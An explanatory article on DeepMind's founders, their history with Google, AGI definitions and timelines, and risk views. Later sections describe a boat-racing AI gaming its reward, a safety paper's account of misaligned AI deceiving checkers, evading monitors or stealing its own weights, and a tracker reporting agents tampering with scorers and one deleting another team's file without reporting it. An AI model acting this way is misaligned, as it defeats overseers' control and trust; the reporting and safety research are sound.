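# DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman on AGI and its risks

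## Who are the three founders, and did they keep control of what they built?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and since 2023 it has operated as Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models. The founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks, when many people in computing did not take that aim seriously. They also thought AGI was dangerous, and they spent most of a decade trying, without success, to keep Google from having sole control of it. Google owns the lab outright, the legal structure the founders wanted was never created, and since August 2026 none of the three has run the lab day to day.

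Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Robert P. Baird gives an example of how that can go wrong in a profile of the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *人工智能时代，哲学能做什么？* (2026). In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described a system whose developers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game and so rewarded it for points. Instead of racing, it circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and scored very well.

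### Three careers

Hassabis came to AI through games. At 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and in his first job he programmed *Theme Park*, an amusement-park simulation that sold 15 million copies, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* in The Economist's magazine *1843*. He started his own studio, Elixir, in 1998 and closed it in 2005 after its ambitious political simulation got lukewarm reviews. Then he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). His best-known paper there showed that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences, which suggests that remembering and imagining depend on some of the same mechanisms. An Australian team questioned the findings of his doctoral work in 2018.

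Hassabis took a research strategy from neuroscience. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep and learns from them, whereas earlier researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought by hand or copy the brain's physical wiring. At DeepMind, this strategy informed its work on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward signal when they succeed, and adjusts its behaviour over very many attempts. AlphaGo, which combined that technique with others, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020 and predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem that had stood for fifty years (biographical note to Hassabis and Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, 2026). Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

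Legg, a New Zealander, has the most theoretical background of the three. He wrote his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, and then moved to UCL, where he met Hassabis.

Suleyman had known Hassabis since their school days and came from outside science. Before DeepMind he helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on policy for the Mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that mediated social conflicts. At DeepMind he ran the applied side, which had to find uses for the research. One use was a system for cooling Google's data centres. DeepMind put the energy saving at 40%, but some insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated, because Google had been optimising its data centres with algorithms long before.

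### The sale to Google

DeepMind's first investors already believed in AGI or feared it. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference near San Francisco that the investor Peter Thiel funded. He had spent a year trying to get invited and, by Hodson's account, wanted a minute with Thiel. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* entry dates the company's incorporation to 23 September 2010 and its official launch to 15 November.

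Elon Musk invested later and for a different reason. Hassabis visited him at SpaceX, his rocket company, where Musk said a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed. Hassabis suggested that he add AI to his list of threats. Musk fell silent for almost a minute, then invested $5 million to monitor what DeepMind was doing, according to *The control key* (2023), which TIME took from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. A few weeks after that conversation, Musk told Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about DeepMind.

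Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million and Baird as $650 million. Hassabis did not strictly need the money, since DeepMind had cash in hand and a plan to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money, as well as computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let him accept both without giving up control. Under those terms, DeepMind would stay in London and operate as a separate entity, Google would not put DeepMind's technology to military use, and an ethics board would oversee the most powerful systems.

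The third promise was backed by a contract. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that both parties had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, which put the ethics board in control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. A second source said that all three founders sat on that board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and neither company has published it, so the evidence for its force comes from anonymous people who had reason to think well of it. Even by their account, the agreement had an obvious gap, because the board's power covered AGI but not budgets, products, staff or any system short of AGI. A parent company ordinarily comes to run a subsidiary by controlling those things.

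The board is known to have met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of AGI by gathering the best developers into a single team, an idea that people sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, and outside backers with a say in safety suited that plan. By the end of the year both men were supporting OpenAI, a new rival, so the founders' first attempt at outside oversight had led to the race that the single team was supposed to prevent. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's account of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis felt the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and used what they heard "to double-cross him". Musk's own complaint was about Page, who had called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk did not trust a company under Page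 to restrain itself.

### DeepMind Health

Google left DeepMind's research alone for some years. The first part of the company it absorbed was Suleyman's health work, which had already run into trouble.

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), agreed to give DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind wanted them to test Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. The app used a standard NHS formula and no AI. The trust argued that patients give implied consent when a hospital shares their records for their own care, but the great majority of these patients had no kidney injury, and DeepMind was using their records to check that the software worked. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that the trust, which was legally responsible for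 the data, had failed to comply with data protection law, in part because it had not properly told patients how their data would be used. The regulator did not fine the trust but required it to change its practices. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and the public's fears about a large technology company handling it.

Suleyman had tried to anticipate those fears. When he launched DeepMind Health in February 2016, he set up an Independent Review Panel of outside figures from health care and technology, and he wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". The panel's independence is disputed. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken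 asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that members had more freedom than directors would, because they had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company in public.

Freedom to criticise did not help when Google, DeepMind's owner, changed its plans for DeepMind Health. Google announced a health division on 8 November 2018, and news followed five days later that DeepMind Health would become part of it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products, a narrower assurance than the one Suleyman had given in 2016. Suleyman left DeepMind at the end of 2019 to work on AI products and policy at Google.

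### The failed separation and the merger

Meanwhile, the founders were negotiating for a separate legal structure for DeepMind, a much bigger change than an ethics board. One model they considered was the kind non-profit organisations use. They argued that no single corporation should control a technology as powerful as the one they were trying to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had collapsed. Hassabis had told staff the month before that the talks were over and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

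Google had little apparent reason to agree. Alphabet, the parent company that Google created in 2015, was DeepMind's only shareholder and covered its losses, which came to £282 million in 2017. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff that year and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million. Hodson thought the founders' real leverage was favourable publicity and the loyalty of researchers who might otherwise go to Facebook or Apple. These gave Google good reason to treat DeepMind gently, but not to let go of an asset that was becoming more valuable each year.

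OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and Google, fearing for its search business, declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented the merger as a way to develop more capable systems faster and more safely. In his own message on Google DeepMind's website, Hassabis said the work now called for "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making.

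The merger ended what remained of the separation promised in 2014, but it also made Hassabis chief executive of the combined unit, which gave him authority over Google's main AI effort for the first time. In return, his lab now had to ship products. An organisation that had resembled a research institute was now in what Baird describes as a fierce commercial race.

### Military use

The ban on military use is the easiest of the promises made at the sale to compare with later events, because Google's later policies, which it loosened in stages, are public.

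In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google adopted AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge didn't rule out all military work, and Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the decision in a blog post. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

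In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. They cited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May a group of London staff began a union drive. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through the UK's conciliation service instead. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one researcher's account of resigning, describes a campaign that began over Google's cloud sales to US immigration and security agencies and grew into an attempt to stop the military deal.

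OpenAI, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, signed agreements similar to Google's. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. Google might have faced a similar penalty if it had held to the 2014 terms. Even so, according to Huxiu's summary of Baird's profile, the opening to the US military goes against what DeepMind and Google agreed at the sale. The sale contract remains private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the opening also breaches a clause still in force.

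### Suleyman at Inflection and Microsoft

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, whose main product was a conversational assistant called Pi. One of his partners was Hoffman, the investor who had attended the meeting at SpaceX. According to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, putting him in charge of its consumer AI products, including the Copilot assistant, and having him report directly to its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

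Instead of buying Inflection, Microsoft paid it about $650 million, according to press reports at the time, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models, with a small part for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got their money back, and the company carried on with a new chief executive. The UK's competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because it did not expect the deal to harm competition.

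Suleyman's role has since changed. In November 2025 he announced that he would lead a Microsoft team working on superintelligence. Copilot has passed to other executives, and by October 2026 Charles Lamanna and Jacob Andreou were in charge of it, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) report on his appearance at a Fortune conference, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*.

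### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Nobody replaced him as chief executive, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

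The company described the change as something Hassabis wanted. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that they had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside engagements. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted room "to focus on the big picture". In public he emphasized science and helping to cure disease through Isomorphic more, AFP reported in *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

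Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported that an updated Gemini model due in June had still not appeared. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, had left for OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the day of the reshuffle. Alphabet's shares fell around 5%, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

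Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

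The two explanations can both be true. Hassabis may well have wanted to leave the daily work, and Google may well have wanted someone else to do it. Hassabis wrote in his message that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", which fits the engineer's account of a gradual handover. The reporting line matters more to the question of control than the motive does. The person who runs DeepMind now answers directly to Google's chief executive, and the founder who negotiated its independence advises him.

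Legg has stayed at the lab throughout. He is its Chief AGI Scientist (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Since September 2026 he has also been managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI.

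## When do they expect AGI, and what do they mean by it?

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman have all given dates between 2027 and 2029 for very capable AI, but each means something different by it. Legg gives even odds that by 2028 a machine will be able to do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Hassabis expects a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's, in 2028 or 2029. Suleyman's date is for AI that can do office work. AI could meet one of these descriptions years before another.

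### Universal intelligence

Legg's first definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where he and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then express it mathematically. The definition does not mention people, and it is central to Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a player who guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player who kept seeing two heads would suspect biased coins and switch. Almost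 any game, puzzle or job can take this form, so one formula can cover them all:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward.
- Σ_μ adds up the results over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
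- V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. The weighting is meant to reward agents that choose the simple explanation.

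If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 2^(−3), or 0.125, and 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Agent A scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, for a total of 0.125. Agent B scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one, for a total of about 0.1135. A gets the higher total even though B does well in both environments and A fails completely in one. Because the simple environment counts 128 times as much as the complex one, B would have to score more than about 0.992 in it to overtake A.

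A narrow specialist scores badly on the full sum, which has infinitely many terms. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, excelled in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The measure favours breadth, but primarily across simple problems.

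Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K. Confirming a value of K means ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can do that, because some programs run forever and no procedure can always identify them. Legg and Hutter called this the main drawback of their definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness looked for a usable substitute and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition was "not straightforward".

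The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem, because a difference of a few bits can change an environment's weight enormously. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice hardly matters, since switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. But suppose another machine needs 10 bits to describe the first environment in the example and 3 to describe the second. Agent A's total falls to about 0.001 and B's rises to about 0.126, so B scores far higher even though neither agent has changed.

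Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to almost any agent. The result is partly a concession, because Hutter helped invent the measure. They imagined an environment that permanently stops all reward once an agent departs from a chosen policy, and a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On such a machine the chosen policy scores close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing, while Hutter's theoretically perfect agent, AIXI, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter called these machines unnatural, but they had no accepted test of what makes a machine natural.

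*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. Without it, Legg and Hutter would need another argument for counting the simple environment 128 times as much as the complex one.

### From a formula to minimal AGI

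Universal intelligence also has no human level marked on its scale, so it can't be used to determine when AGI has arrived. For that, Legg defines AGI more plainly as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He suggested the term AGI to the researcher Ben Goertzel in 2001 for the title of a book. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Legg did not know that Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997.

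The plain definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-authored, tries to make it more precise. It rates systems by performance and generality, and leaves out physical tasks. "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert AGI" must reach the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso AGI" the 99th, while a general system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals one level below Competent as of September 2023, and classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow.

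Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people meant by AGI, but they did not say which tasks a system must be tested on or what share it must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five levels of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels and that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote them. That gives Google DeepMind a large say in whether its own models qualify.

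In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to make these measurements. Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs (such as speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An independent party would audit the tasks and results. Each system would then get a profile showing the percentage of people it beats in each faculty.

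A profile shows a system's weak faculties even when its other faculties are strong. In the earlier example, A's lowest score is 0 and B's is 0.9, so ranking them by lowest score would put B first, whereas universal intelligence puts A first. But the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and in March 2026 the available tests still had large gaps, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

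### Legg's date

At the end of 2009, before DeepMind existed, Legg wrote in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, though the average of his estimates was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He argued that computing power would no longer be the obstacle and that researchers mainly needed the right algorithms. He saw hints in neuroscience, because the brain seemed to use reinforcement learning. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do its job in an AGI.

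One commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. His median estimate had hardly changed since 2009, but he now considered a late arrival much more likely. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance by 2028 (Losey 2023, *Shane Legg's Vision*).

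In December 2025, Legg gave the mathematician Hannah Fry the same odds in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), this time for what he calls minimal AGI, a machine that meets his plain definition. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Legg also proposed a test for minimal AGI. A system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for a task it fails, and it would pass only if they found none.

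Legg's change of wording from "human-level" to "minimal" makes an old ambiguity explicit more than it changes his target. In the 2011 interview he had already called "human level" a vague term, since a machine would surely be better than people at some things and worse at others. Morris and colleagues also cite his 2008 thesis for the definition based on what people can typically do. But he used to give one date and now gives two, so a sceptic could say, with some justification, that he has kept his date by lowering the bar.

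### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. He was a student when Deep Blue played Kasparov. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled being more impressed by Kasparov's brain than by the machine, because Kasparov could compete with it at chess and also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics.

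Hassabis has proposed testing for such breadth and originality by training a system only on what people knew before a certain date and seeing whether it can make Einstein's discoveries by itself. In Kanchwala's account, the cutoff is 1911 and the system must come up with general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. In 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, the cutoff is 1901 and the system must produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity. A system with the 1911 cutoff could therefore start from special relativity, while one with the 1901 cutoff would have to discover it. Either test would be hard to run fairly, because developers would have to train a capable model on old texts alone, and one modern physics textbook among them could reveal the answer.

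Nearly everyone would fail either version of the test, so it fits Legg's full AGI much better than his minimal AGI. This affects how the two men's dates compare.

Hassabis has quickly shortened his timeline for AGI. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces his forecasts from December 2025, and the other accounts include the intermediate ones.

| When he said it | Forecast | Years implied | Reported by |
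|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | 24matins |
| Early 2026 | Three to five years | 2029–2031 | Kanchwala |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Kanchwala |

His estimates may not have shortened as steadily as the table suggests, because Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer time frames from his appearances in early 2026. But the overall trend is clearly toward earlier dates. In October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

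In December 2025 Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035 roughly matched Legg's dates for full AGI. Hassabis has since brought his forecast forward by several years, and 24matins links the change partly to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. He has also admitted to using a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously, though that doesn't mean he adjusts the dates for effect.

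In April 2026 he said AI still lacked several abilities. One was continual learning, because people can apply what they learn from an experience elsewhere, while models do not naturally update their knowledge as they go. Another was memory, since assistants can lose track of a conversation even when they can take in more text at once. The third was consistent reasoning, as systems could solve a difficult mathematical problem and then make mistakes in elementary logic.

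Others in the industry think AGI is already here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that humanity had entered the age of AGI, as 程 reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he thought AGI had arrived. Hassabis could accept everything they say about what the models do and still disagree that they are AGI, because his definition requires more.

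### Suleyman and office work

In a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman proposed a milestone called "artificial capable intelligence", meaning AI that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the real world. To pass his test for it, which he called a modern Turing test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. To pass Alan Turing's original test, a machine only had to pass for a person in written conversation.

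Morris and colleagues liked the emphasis on a long, realistic task that people value, but pointed out that profit is a narrow measure and a risky goal. Like the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points, a system told only to make a million dollars might find ways to do it that nobody wanted. A single success would not prove much, since a reckless bet can multiply money tenfold by luck.

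Suleyman's recent forecasts are about office work. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within a year to 18 months, and he named accounting, law, marketing and project management. By June, according to *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (Okemwa, 2026), he was saying that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. In December he said that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

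The December forecast differs from the earlier one by more than Lichtenberg's description, "slightly roomier", suggests. The deadline moved from August 2027 at the latest to 2028, and "most" tasks became "many, if not most". Suleyman also switched from predicting automation to predicting performance. A model can outdo an accountant on a task for years before firms trust it with the accounts, because of law, liability and habit. The December forecast is therefore more careful, but it implies much less about jobs. Morris and colleagues had recommended separating performance from automation in 2023, when they argued that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it.

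### Who gains from a short forecast?

All three men work for companies that sell AI, and a forecast that AGI is near can help attract investors and customers. Hassabis said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" and might have other motives, such as raising money.

The suspicion fits Suleyman's February forecast best, because Microsoft sells AI to the offices he was describing. He has since softened that forecast. The suspicion is harder to judge for Hassabis, who moved his AGI dates closer while Google was struggling to keep up with its rivals. Agents were also becoming more useful then, and it's unclear from the timing alone which mattered more.

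Commercial interest cannot explain where Legg's date came from. When he published the 2028 average, he was a researcher at UCL with no AI company to promote, and he had held roughly the same view for a decade. He later founded a company because he believed AGI was coming.

That shows he didn't invent the date to sell something, but the date could still be wrong. He has been publicly committed to it for seventeen years, which can make a forecast hard to give up. Many people have guessed when AGI would arrive, so some guesses were bound to look plausible in 2026 even if the reasoning behind them was poor. Legg's forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If it hasn't arrived by 2029, he could still say that his estimate was reasonable.

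## How dangerous do they think it is?

All three founders think AI could do catastrophic harm, but they worry about different causes. Legg has long worried about a very capable machine with the wrong goals. Hassabis fears people who misuse AI and autonomous systems that get out of control, and he thinks the race between labs makes both dangers worse. Suleyman once dismissed talk of existential risk as a distraction, but he now thinks people could lose control of AI, especially if companies train it to believe that it has rights. Legg has given only a very wide range for the risk, and Hassabis refuses to give a number.

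### Legg's range

Legg's 2008 thesis ended with a warning that follows from his definition of intelligence. A machine with very high universal intelligence could achieve almost any goal in almost any environment, so it would have nearly absolute power. Legg's measure counts only how well an agent obtains reward, so a machine could score near the top while pursuing something terrible. Legg thought careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity.

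In the 2011 interview where he gave 2028 as his median date for human-level AI, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen close behind. The interviewer, who was writing the *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the time frame. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

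The question assumed that developers had already got AI wrong, so those figures are not Legg's overall odds of extinction. If the chance of badly made AI were one in five, for example, the risk of extinction from it would be between 1% and 10%. Legg did not say how likely he thought badly made AI was.

In 2011, he thought too few researchers took the risk seriously. But he also worried that large companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic about it in secret.

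At that time he doubted that anyone could work out how to make AGI safe before knowing what it would look like. By 2023 he had a proposal. He told Patel that containing a system far more capable than people was unlikely to work, so the system itself had to be ethical. It would need to understand the world well enough to predict the results of its actions, and human ethics well enough to judge them. Before acting, it would reason explicitly through its options and check its choice against the ethical principles people had given it. A system that had to cut a hospital's costs, for example, would foresee that closing intensive care would kill patients and reject that option.

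People could then inspect the reasoning as well as the result. That helps only if a system's written reasoning drives its decision, and in 2025 Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that nobody could yet reliably check whether it does.

### Four routes to severe harm

That acknowledgement comes from the lab's fullest account of how AGI could go wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper with 30 authors including Legg, consider harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. They sort the risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends the harm:

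- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend. It might give a wrong answer that it knows is wrong but that human checkers will accept.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
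- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The routes can overlap. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Shah and colleagues deal only with misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they think ordinary testing makes severe harm from them much less likely, and structural risks because they think these call for norms and institutions that a developer can't create alone. Leaving out structural risks is a large gap, because they include a race in which every lab cuts corners to keep up with the others.

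To prevent misuse, the lab first tests whether a model could seriously help with something like a cyberattack. If it could, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who try to get round the refusals, restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users and protect the weights from theft. A "red team" then attacks these defences, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, because a real attacker might try much harder. Removing a dangerous ability from the model would be better, but researchers had not found a dependable way to do so.

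Misalignment calls for two lines of defence. The first is training, which depends on telling good behaviour from bad. That gets harder as models become more capable than the people who judge them, much as a human supervisor would struggle to assess a move by AlphaGo. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to help. Two copies of a model could show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers, and the judge could then penalise flaws he or she would have missed. Developers would also search for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly, and train it on those.

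The second line of defence is designed on the assumption that training has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limiting what it can reach and recording what it does. An automated monitor that uses little compute checks the model's actions and passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. But the monitors are AI systems too, and a misaligned one might let a bad action through. If developers also use a monitor's verdicts in training, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

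Even if all of this worked at one lab, a criminal could switch to a model from another lab with weaker defences. Shah and colleagues therefore consider governance at least as important as the technical work. They leave for later research the new risks that superintelligence might bring.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its controller wants is more useful to a thief or tyrant who gains control of it. They think alignment methods could avoid this in principle, and they emphasize good governance.

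### How often Google's models cheat

Recent tests suggest that mild misalignment is common in some of Google's models. One part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating can mean tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

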